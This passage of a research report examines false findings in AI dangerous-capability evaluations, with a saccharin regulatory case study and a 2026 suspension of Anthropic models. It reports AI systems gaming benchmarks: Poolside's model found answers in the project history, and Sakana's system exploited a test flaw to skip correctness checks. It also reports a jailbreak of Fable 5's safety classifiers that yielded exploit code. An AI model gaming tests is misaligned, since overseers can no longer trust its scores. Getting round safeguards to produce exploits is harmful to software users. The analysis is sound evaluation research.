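The trial also tested only some of the people that developers worry about. OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes helping an expert to develop a new threat, and a trial with novices provides no evidence about that. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and models have improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate tasks, so an amateur working alone would probably find the whole process harder.

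### Rare capabilities and repeated tests

A fairly accurate test can still produce mostly false findings if the ability it detects is rare. Suppose developers test 20 models, and only one is truly over a threshold. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches nine out of ten models that are over the line, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 19 out of 20 that are not. On average, it will produce these findings:

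- True findings: 1 × 0.90 = 0.90
- False findings: 19 × 0.05 = 0.95

About half of all findings (0.95 out of 1.85, or 51%) are therefore wrong, even though the test misjudges only one in 20 of the models below the threshold. If five of the 20 models were over the threshold, there would be 4.5 true findings and 0.75 false ones, so only 14% would be wrong. A positive result is therefore more trustworthy when dangerous abilities are common.

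These error rates are invented. Nobody can measure the real ones without knowing for certain which models are over the threshold. The real rates would also vary by model, because a test is much more likely to misjudge a model just below the threshold than one far from it.

Developers also make a false alarm more likely when they test a model repeatedly, for example at several checkpoints (versions saved during training). If the model stays below the threshold throughout and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% after ten tests (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% after 20. A policy that halts training at the first positive result would then stop many models that never crossed the threshold, unless it required confirmation.

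In practice, errors at different checkpoints are correlated, because evaluators give every checkpoint the same test and each checkpoint shares most of its training with the one before. This makes a chance false alarm less likely than the calculation suggests. But if the test is faulty, it may produce false positives at checkpoint after checkpoint, and the repeated result will look like confirmation.

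Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company caught an inflated score. Its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend of training, which would have put the model ahead of much larger ones. Staff became suspicious because its scores on other tests had not moved. The model had learned to find the solutions in the project history.

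A second test gives meaningful protection against false findings if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Suppose the 20 models take two tests with the error rates above, the tests' errors are independent, and a finding requires both to be positive. The expected number of false findings drops from 0.95 to about 0.05, and only about 6% of findings are wrong. However, the chance of missing the one dangerous model rises from 10% to 19%, which is a serious drawback if the harm would be irreversible.

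### Too little help and too much

Elicitation can distort a score in either direction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example of too little elicitation lowering a score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it, the score rose to 38.3%.

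OpenAI wants its models to score well, but it used the same settings as in its own products. ARC Prize later measured a large gain from similar settings with Astra. A developer that tested for dangerous abilities without these settings could have missed something its customers were able to do.

An evaluation inflates a model's score when it gives the model help that no real user would have. Luo and colleagues describe a programming task in which the model was told the first six characters of the correct answer. The model passed by inventing a number that happened to produce a result beginning with those characters. An attacker who didn't already know the answer could not have given that hint. Unlimited attempts can inflate a score in the same way if a grader tells the model after each attempt whether it succeeded. Such feedback is fairly realistic for cyberattacks, where an attacker can often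 see whether a break-in worked, but much less realistic for biology, where checking an attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

Whether help is unrealistic also depends on whom the threshold describes. ARC Prize tested Astra with a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The tools make the comparison with people unfair, but a real attacker could let the model use a computer. Prompts that specialists spent months refining would be fair in a test for a threshold about hostile governments, but they would overstate the danger for a threshold about novices, at least until somebody published them.

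## Public claims about AI capabilities that did not survive scrutiny

There are few, if any, withdrawn halt findings to study, but outsiders have refuted several public claims by companies about what their models can do. These cases give some idea of who notices an overstated capability and what evidence they need to prove that it was overstated.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise. According to Tech Brew (2024), a separate paper had scored GPT-4 at 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the version many states share. Those states set their pass marks between 260 and 272, as Fast Company Middle East noted, so 297 would pass in all of them.

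The ranking was the weak part of the claim. Bar examiners don't release percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to compare the score with those of some group of candidates. *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4 came close to the 90th percentile only when compared with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that GPT-4 was below the 70th percentile in a fairer comparison. Martínez thought GPT-4 should be compared with first-time test-takers or, if the aim was to compare it with lawyers, with people who had passed. He also had doubts about the score itself.

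Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted the first version of his paper on 18 May 2023, about two months after OpenAI's claim. The journal version came out on 30 March 2024, and news outlets reported the correction that April, a year after the claim.

The same mistake could affect a halt finding, because developers often judge a dangerous ability by comparing the model with people. For instance, OpenAI compared o3's score on a biology test with the median score of 19 scientists. If the scientists had been weaker, o3 would have appeared further ahead.

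### Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer"

In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. The system then tried to make the kernels faster with an evolutionary method, producing variants and keeping the best. Sakana claimed speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over the kernels in PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

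People on the social network X soon tested the claim. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, and Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's code contained a subtle error. Another user, main_horse, tested the kernels and helped identify the problem. Sakana thanked this user in its statement of 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. A kernel was supposed to count only if it gave the right answer. The system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, and in a number of cases it used the flaw to avoid this check, so a kernel could be very fast without being correct.

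Sakana corrected the claim within days. In a statement quoted by Bizety's *Cool Startup*, it apologised, said it had made its harness more robust, and promised a revised version of the work. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) carried a 24 February update saying that outside analysis had failed to verify the speed-ups.

It is less clear how much of the claim survived. The press report that Kowatek reposted said the system "didn't work", but Clark thought some of the results were impressive and only some of the kernels were bogus. The cheating proved that Sakana's figures were unreliable, but the system might still have been able to write faster kernels. To find out, somebody had to rerun the kernels with a working check.

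### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has run a website since 2023 that catalogues the many hundreds of mathematical problems that Paul Erdős posed and marks each one as solved or open. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into the much larger claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

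Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and his website listed them as open only because he didn't know about those papers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Weil deleted his post and that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The post was gone within days. Olson (2025) wrote about its deletion on Wednesday 22 October, in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, and dated the blunder to the previous weekend.

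Olson wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". That seems unfair to GPT-5, since Bloom's complaint was that Weil had described references the model found as new solutions. Sakana's test was faulty, but here the model had done something useful and people misreported it. Halt findings can be misreported in the same way. For example, a news report turned OpenAI's "cannot rule out" into an assessment that Astra was "critical".

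Bloom's correction settled the matter in mathematics because the question was whether GPT-5 had solved anything new. A similar correction would settle less in biology. Someone who wants to make a weapon doesn't need an original method, so a model that finds a forgotten paper containing the missing step might give real uplift. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the threshold requires originality before accepting "it only found existing work" as a reason to withdraw a finding.

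### Claude and the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, with the first results from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had given Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to search enormous databases for interesting new ones. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA next to one of the enzymes, in a group of very large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles the repeats in CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists have adapted for editing genes.

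Anthropic said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their results but had discussed them with Claude, and Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. The New York Times reviewed his messages and other records, which seemed to show that he had used Claude extensively in the research. Its article also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

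Part of the dispute is about who was first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reported that a 2021 paper had even described the stretch of DNA beside the enzyme. Anthropic replied to Mestre that it knew of no published work describing the whole system. Mestre said his team had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier, but that work was unpublished, so both statements can be true.

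Whether Claude worked out the pattern itself matters more for judging the model's ability. If it did, it has the ability even if Mestre found the pattern years earlier. But Claude might have been repeating what it had learned if his drafts had ended up in its training data. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

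Anthropic's scientists also offered some direct evidence. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues wrote that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the odd repeats. They traced this recognition to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model can recognise such a pattern, but it doesn't rule out that something in the training data also made the model more likely to look there or to treat the pattern as important.

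The Irish Times noted that Anthropic had not described its exact prompts. Mestre was suspicious because Claude had found such rare enzymes so quickly and had drawn on the same 2022 experiment as his team, but he admitted that "coincidences happen" and that he couldn't be sure. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work. Anthropic's claim has therefore not been refuted, but outsiders cannot confirm that Claude worked independently.

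### Who found the errors, and what they could see

Outsiders raised the objection in all four cases, partly because a company that catches its own mistake before an announcement has nothing to correct in public. Poolside, for example, noticed that its model's score was suspiciously high and discovered that the model had been finding the answers.

The speed of correction depended largely on what outsiders could examine. Sakana had published its kernels, so people could run them and check the results. Bloom could read the papers that GPT-5 had found. Martínez had to estimate percentiles from incomplete exam statistics, which took longer and left room for argument about the right comparison group. Mestre can't inspect Claude's training data, and his objection remains unresolved.

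Bloom and Mestre needed expertise as well as access, and they were among the few people who knew their subjects well enough to see that something was wrong. A general reader would have had no reason to suspect that a problem marked "open" on a respected website had a published solution.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often halt findings are wrong. Companies choose which results to publicize in order to impress customers and investors. When Anthropic announced the enzyme discovery, it was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. Competitors have good reason to look for mistakes in such claims, and staff of rival companies joined in the criticism of both Sakana and OpenAI. A halt finding reverses these incentives, because the developer would like it to be wrong and competitors may be content to see the model off the market.

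The evidence for a halt finding may also be secret. Nobody can safely publish a working attack on a widely used browser, or the details of how a model helped with a pathogen, for outsiders to check. An unfounded halt finding might therefore go uncorrected for much longer than Sakana's speed-up claims did, and it would meanwhile be missing from any list of known errors.

Giving an outside organisation access to confidential data allows a partial check on a company's claims. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees, but the company's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the size of the acceleration.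 METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too high. Outside access is much better than relying on the company's word, but other researchers still can't redo the calculation.

### When a corrected claim comes true

Weil's claim about GPT-5 became true of other OpenAI models within a year. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and Bloom helped verify the paper. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems. SiliconANGLE reported that Bloom called the results "big news" and rated them above the May result, although none of the ten had yet been peer reviewed.

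eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out a weakness in the August announcement. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many. Ten successes out of 20 attempts would be far more impressive than ten out of 2,000. eWeek suggested choosing a set of open problems in advance and counting every failure.

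Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a test of this kind on 1 September. Bloom chose 68 problems that he thought were both important and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems then open (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

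The models had no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. This makes a repeat of the GPT-5 mistake less likely, but the library could still contain a published solution that Bloom overlooked, as has happened before. That seems improbable for problems this prominent, and a model would still have to translate the old proof into Lean.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, and each took about 15 or 16 hours. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem when the failures are included.

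The rules probably kept the score down. OpenAI's 18-page proof from May became 1.2 million lines of Lean when people formalised it, and a model in Epoch AI's test has to do that sort of work within its $300 budget. Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems this way, but each solution cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

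*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so the figure is not comparable to Astra's 3%. But anyone who concluded from the September result that such problems would stay out of reach would have been wrong within two months.

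These later successes don't make Weil's claim right, since GPT-5 had not solved the ten problems. If a policy had halted GPT-5 because of that claim, the halt would have been wrongful, even though a newer model solved an open Erdős problem seven months later. Bloom's correction also provided no evidence about the newer model. A correction applies to one model at one date, and Astra's extra solutions suggest that it should also be limited to a particular budget and harness. A reviewer who withdraws a finding should state the model, date, budget and harness, and the developer should test the next model from scratch.

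A correction can also be out of date as soon as it is made, because a model may have abilities that nobody has tried to use. One of Astra's ten results was a proof that nonsofic groups exist, which settled an open question in algebra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who asked them had the advantage of knowing that an AI model could solve the problem. Even so, the two models could apparently have done it earlier if someone had asked, so the lack of known successes was poor evidence that they couldn't.

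## Saccharin's removal from the lists of carcinogens

Public health agencies sometimes withdraw a finding, and because they publish their evidence, their records show in detail how they did it. Saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, spent 19 years on the US government's list of suspected human carcinogens. It did cause bladder tumours in rats, as several laboratories found. The government removed it from the list after researchers worked out how the tumours formed and why people were unlikely to get them.

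### The rat experiments

Americans began eating much more saccharin after 1969, when the government banned a rival sweetener, cyclamate. By 1972 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had doubts about saccharin's safety and left it on the market only under an interim rule. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, complained in 1976 that the interim period, which was meant to be limited, would last about six years.

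The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Report on Carcinogens Background Document for Saccharin* (1999) describes four experiments that met modern standards and in which sodium saccharin, a salt of the sweetener, produced bladder tumours in male rats. In the first, which Tisdel and colleagues published in 1974, 7 of 20 male rats fed a diet containing 5% sodium saccharin developed bladder cancer, compared with none of the 20 control rats.

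A Canadian study prompted the FDA to act in 1977. Arnold and colleagues, who published it in full in 1980, fed the same 5% diet to rats and then to their offspring. Bladder tumours appeared in 7 of 38 males in the first generation, compared with 1 of 36 controls, and in 12 of 45 males in the second, compared with none of 42 controls. Females showed no statistically significant increase.

Opponents of a ban compared the dose to 800 cans of diet soda a day, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. The number depends on the amount of sweetener assumed per can. A rat on the 5% diet ate roughly 2,500 milligrams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight each day. To match that, a 70-kilogram adult would have to drink about 1,200 cans a day at the highest concentration the FDA allowed, or about 500 by another conversion in the National Toxicology Program's document. Toxicologists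 use such doses because a low dose might cause tumours too rarely to show up in a few dozen rats.

FEMA's *GRAS Substances (3526-3596)*, written by an industry panel, made the more useful point that the Canadian study had no control group to separate saccharin's effect from that of the extra sodium in the diet.

Schoenig and colleagues (1985) then ran a much larger experiment on male rats, which confirmed the tumours and measured how they varied with dose:

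| Sodium saccharin in the diet | Rats with bladder tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 324 | 0% |
| 1% | 5 of 658 | 0.8% |
| 3% | 8 of 472 | 1.7% |
| 4% | 12 of 189 | 6.3% |
| 5% | 15 of 120 | 12.5% |
| 6.25% | 20 of 120 | 16.7% |
| 7.5% | 37 of 118 | 31.4% |

Tumours became steadily more common as the dose rose, which is strong evidence that the diet caused them. The increase was statistically significant at doses of 4% and above. Schoenig and colleagues concluded that the 1% dose had no effect, partly because their laboratory had seen similar numbers of tumours in earlier control rats.

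### The ban that Congress blocked

A legal provision called the Delaney Clause required the FDA to ban any food additive that caused cancer in animals, so in March 1977 the agency announced a plan to ban saccharin. It published a detailed proposal in the Federal Register on 15 April.

The proposal would have ended the use of saccharin in prepared foods and drinks, in animal feed, and in cosmetics that people are likely to swallow, such as toothpaste. Manufacturers of table-top sweeteners could have applied to sell them as drugs, with a warning that saccharin "may increase your risk of cancer". The FDA did not plan to recall products already on sale, because it thought the danger came from years of use.

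Saccharin was then the only sweetener left for people who had to avoid sugar, such as diabetics. In November 1977, Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which stopped the FDA from acting against saccharin for 18 months. The act also required a label warning that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". Congress later extended the moratorium, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991.

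The act was a political settlement and did not overturn the finding. *Focus on...food safety* (1979) reported that the FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, still regarded saccharin as a potential human carcinogen and thought the law required a ban. The label accurately described the results in rats.

Other bodies acted on the same evidence. A joint committee of two United Nations agencies lowered its acceptable daily intake from 5 to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to Vavasour's *Saccharin and Its Salts*. In 1981, the National Toxicology Program, which compiles the US government's list of carcinogens, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen", the lower of its two categories. According to *Saccharin Removed from CERCLA Hazardous Substance List*, by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency added saccharin to its list of hazardous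 substances in 1985 solely because of the evidence that it might cause cancer in people.

### How the tumours form

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which belongs to the World Health Organization, reviewed two decades of research into why the rats fell ill. IARC's *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999) and the National Toxicology Program's document together support this sequence:

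1. A young rat eats a diet containing several per cent sodium saccharin. Its body does not break the saccharin down but passes it into the urine, along with a large amount of sodium.
2. If the urine has a pH of at least 6.5 and contains a lot of calcium phosphate and protein, solid particles of calcium phosphate form in it.
3. The particles kill cells in the bladder lining.
4. The surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones, and the lining thickens.
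5. The damage and regrowth continue for most of the rat's life. Every division is another chance for a genetic error, and some of the cells eventually form tumours.

Several experiments suggest that the state of the urine, rather than any direct effect of saccharin on DNA, causes the bladder injury. The acid form of saccharin produces about the same concentration of saccharin in the urine as the sodium salt but does not injure the bladder. Other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, have effects similar to those of sodium saccharin, so the industry panel was right to ask about sodium. Rats of a strain that lacks a protein common in male rats' urine showed little or no extra cell growth.

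The age at which rats start eating saccharin also affects whether they develop bladder tumours. In Schoenig and colleagues' experiment, none of the 122 rats exposed only in the womb developed these tumours, but 12 of the 120 exposed from birth onwards did. Cells in the bladder lining divide quickly around the age of weaning, which may be why early exposure is so harmful. Several other studies started with older rats, which helps to explain why they found no tumours.

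People's bladders differ in the second step. IARC concluded that the necessary combination of high pH, calcium phosphate, protein and concentrated urine appears to be unique to rats. Male rats naturally excrete a lot of protein. People also consume far less saccharin, generally under 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day by IARC's estimate. A government spokesman quoted in Salon's *Feds drop saccharin from the list of cancer-causing chemicals* (2000) said in May 2000 that rat and human urine were "so different" that people were unlikely to develop such tumours.

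Some details remained unsettled. The National Toxicology Program attributed the damage mainly to crystals containing silicon, not calcium phosphate. It also acknowledged that researchers had done much less work on the mechanism in female rats and in mice. Both agencies still agreed that solids in the urine injured the bladder lining and that the regrowth led to tumours. The risk to humans depended less on what the solids were made of than on whether they would form in human urine.

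### Evidence from people and monkeys

Most human studies asked bladder cancer patients and similar people without the disease about their use of sweeteners, then compared the answers. The results are relative risks, which estimate how many times as likely users are to get the disease as non-users. A relative risk of 1 means no difference.

Hoover and Strasser (1980) interviewed 3,010 American patients and 5,783 controls. For people who had ever used artificial sweeteners, the relative risk was 0.99 for men (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.10) and 1.07 for women (0.89 to 1.29). The risk was higher in some small groups. Among women who had never smoked or worked with substances known to cause bladder cancer, those who used a table-top sweetener at least twice a day for more than ten years had a relative risk of 2.7, but that figure came from only 16 patients and 18 controls.

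A study that looks at many small groups will probably find a high risk in some of them by chance. If heavy use were dangerous, the same groups should be affected across studies, but they weren't. IARC noted that three studies had found high risks among very heavy users, one only in men and two only in women. An early Canadian study found a relative risk of about 1.6 for men, but some of the same researchers later failed to confirm it in a study with 826 patients. Elcock and Morgan (1993) pooled 12 studies and got a relative risk of about 0.96 for both sexes.

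Most of these studies asked about artificial sweeteners in general rather than saccharin alone. They also might have missed a cancer that takes decades to develop, because few Americans had used sweeteners heavily before the mid-1960s. Morrison and colleagues (1982) partly addressed this second weakness by studying 848 patients in Manchester and Nagoya, where people had been using sweeteners, nearly always saccharin, for 30 to 40 years. They found no overall increase in risk in either city. The National Toxicology Program still could not rule out a small risk for some groups, such as heavy users.

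A long experiment with monkeys was reassuring but weak. Thorgeirsson and colleagues (1994) gave 20 monkeys 25 milligrams of sodium saccharin per kilogram every day for at least 20 years, starting in their first year of life. Five died of infections or unknown causes, and none of the 20 showed any sign of tumours. Later examinations of the 15 survivors found no calcium phosphate particles in their urine.

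IARC pointed out that the study used few animals and a low dose. The dose was equivalent to about five cans of diet soda a day for an adult, or one hundredth of what the Canadian rats had eaten. The sample was too small to rule out even a fairly common effect. If a tenth of monkeys treated this way developed tumours, a group of 20 would have none about 12% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the view that ordinary use is safe, but it can't show whether monkeys would be immune to the doses that harmed rats.

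### The split vote and the delisting

In 1996, the Department of Health and Human Services changed its criteria for the list of carcinogens. Reviewers could now consider how a substance causes cancer as well as the results of standard two-year tests on rodents, and anyone could petition for a substance's removal. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, petitioned to remove saccharin that year.

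Two committees of government scientists voted 7–3 and 6–2 to remove saccharin from the list, but on 31 October 1997 a panel of outside advisers voted 4–3 to keep it. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *Panel Recommends that Saccharin Remain on U.S. List of Carcinogens* (1997) gives some of their reasons. Several were surprised that the rats' doses were not more extreme compared with what children might consume. Some accepted that rats might handle saccharin differently but were unwilling to conclude that it had no effect in humans. A consultant from the National Cancer Institute doubted that saccharin was a major cause of bladder cancer but found some of the subgroup results "troubling".

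The concern about children had some basis. In a US food survey from 1977–78, the highest-consuming tenth of children aged three to five took in at least 20 milligrams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight a day, about twice as much as the highest-consuming adults. The lowest dose that caused a statistically significant increase in tumours was roughly 2,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 100 times as much. This margin is wide but much narrower than the popular comparison with thousands of cans of soda suggests.

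The advisers also disagreed about how much doubt should keep a substance listed. The category covered substances "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in humans, and a theoretical possibility of harm does not meet that description. Anyone who wanted proof that saccharin was harmless would still have voted to keep it listed, because no study could provide that proof.

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Chemical Repository* (1991) records that IARC had classified saccharin as a possible human carcinogen. In 1999 IARC moved it to Group 3, "not classifiable", but did not declare it safe. IARC still found "sufficient" evidence that sodium saccharin causes cancer in animals, but judged that the mechanism was not relevant to humans.

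In May 2000, the National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list. Its *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens* explains that the rat tumours seemed to arise in a way that doesn't apply to people, and that human data did not suggest a hazard. It also acknowledges that nobody can be absolutely certain saccharin is harmless. Later that year, President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010).

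Michael Jacobson, the head of a consumer group, had argued against delisting at the 1997 meeting and called the decision "a serious mistake". In the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, he said that saccharin had caused cancer in other organs in animals, including the lungs and ovaries, that it made other carcinogens more potent, and that the best human study had found a correlation with bladder cancer.

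The first claim conflicts with IARC's conclusion that the bladder was the only organ affected. One mouse study reported thyroid cancer in 8 of the 20 animals on the highest dose, but it did not give the rate among its controls. The human correlation appears to be the one that Hoover and Strasser found in small groups. Jacobson's claim about other carcinogens had better support. Rats that first received a known bladder carcinogen developed more tumours, or developed them sooner, if they then ate sodium saccharin. Repeated regrowth of the bladder lining could explain this too, in which case the effect would not apply to people. However, the National Toxicology Program acknowledged that nobody had studied the question adequately in female rats.

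### What overturned the finding

Saccharin was removed from the lists because a causal explanation of the rat tumours, together with data from people, corrected a mistaken inference from rats to humans. The removal did not depend on showing that the rat experiments were wrong, and the 1985 study had made the evidence from rats stronger than it was when the FDA proposed its ban. Either the explanation or the human data would have been much weaker alone, because the human studies would still have left open a small risk or a long delay before cancers appeared, and regulators relying only on the explanation would have had to trust that no other mechanism was at work in people.

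The correction also depended on a change in the rules, because the 1996 criteria allowed reviewers to consider the mechanism. Cohen and colleagues had already proposed most of the sequence in 1991, nine years before the delisting. The government also had substantial new evidence about saccharin, so it had not simply relaxed its standard to suit the industry. But that evidence might have made little difference under rules based only on whether animals got tumours.

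The warning label ended 23 years after the FDA's proposal, and saccharin stayed on other lists even longer. California had listed saccharin because IARC and the National Toxicology Program did, and it removed the listing within a year of the federal decision, according to OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001). The EPA waited for a petition, which the Calorie Control Council submitted in 2003, and granted it on 17 December 2010. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010) relied on cancer evaluations that IARC and the National Toxicology Program had completed a decade earlier. Companies had to treat discarded pure saccharin as hazardous waste until the change took effect in January 2011.

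The United States reversed its finding on saccharin but has kept its 1969 ban on cyclamate in food, although many reviewers think the evidence no longer supports the ban. Canada still allowed cyclamate when it announced a ban on saccharin in 1977. Schmähl and Habs (1984) fed two generations of rats a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin, at up to 5% of their diet, and found that it did not cause cancer. With about 70 rats at each dose, the experiment was too small to settle the matter alone.

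To sell cyclamate in food again, a manufacturer would have to convince the FDA that it is safe, which is harder than showing that the evidence against it is weak. Saccharin's makers never had to win back permission to sell it, because Congress kept it on the market throughout the dispute.

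## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The agencies that took saccharin off their lists publicly explained why they changed their minds. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, then withdrew the restrictions 18 days later with much less explanation. There is fairly good evidence that officials overestimated the danger, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute.

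### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with a possible cyberattack.

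Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of these safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to the treasury secretary.

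An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not describe the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026, the fullest early account). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

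On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day.

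### Access, not training

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals. The order did not stop Anthropic from training these or any other models. Its restriction on foreign staff may have disrupted Anthropic's internal research, but the research remained legal. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, halts development.

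Both sides also agreed that the underlying model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards still kept its dangerous abilities from the public. Nobody claims that officials mistook a weak model for a strong one, so the case is not strictly a false positive. It is still useful because many specialists thought the government had misread the evidence it used to force a model off the market.

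The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. If a court had struck down the order because remote access is not an export, Fable 5 could have returned without anyone deciding whether its safeguards worked.

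### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

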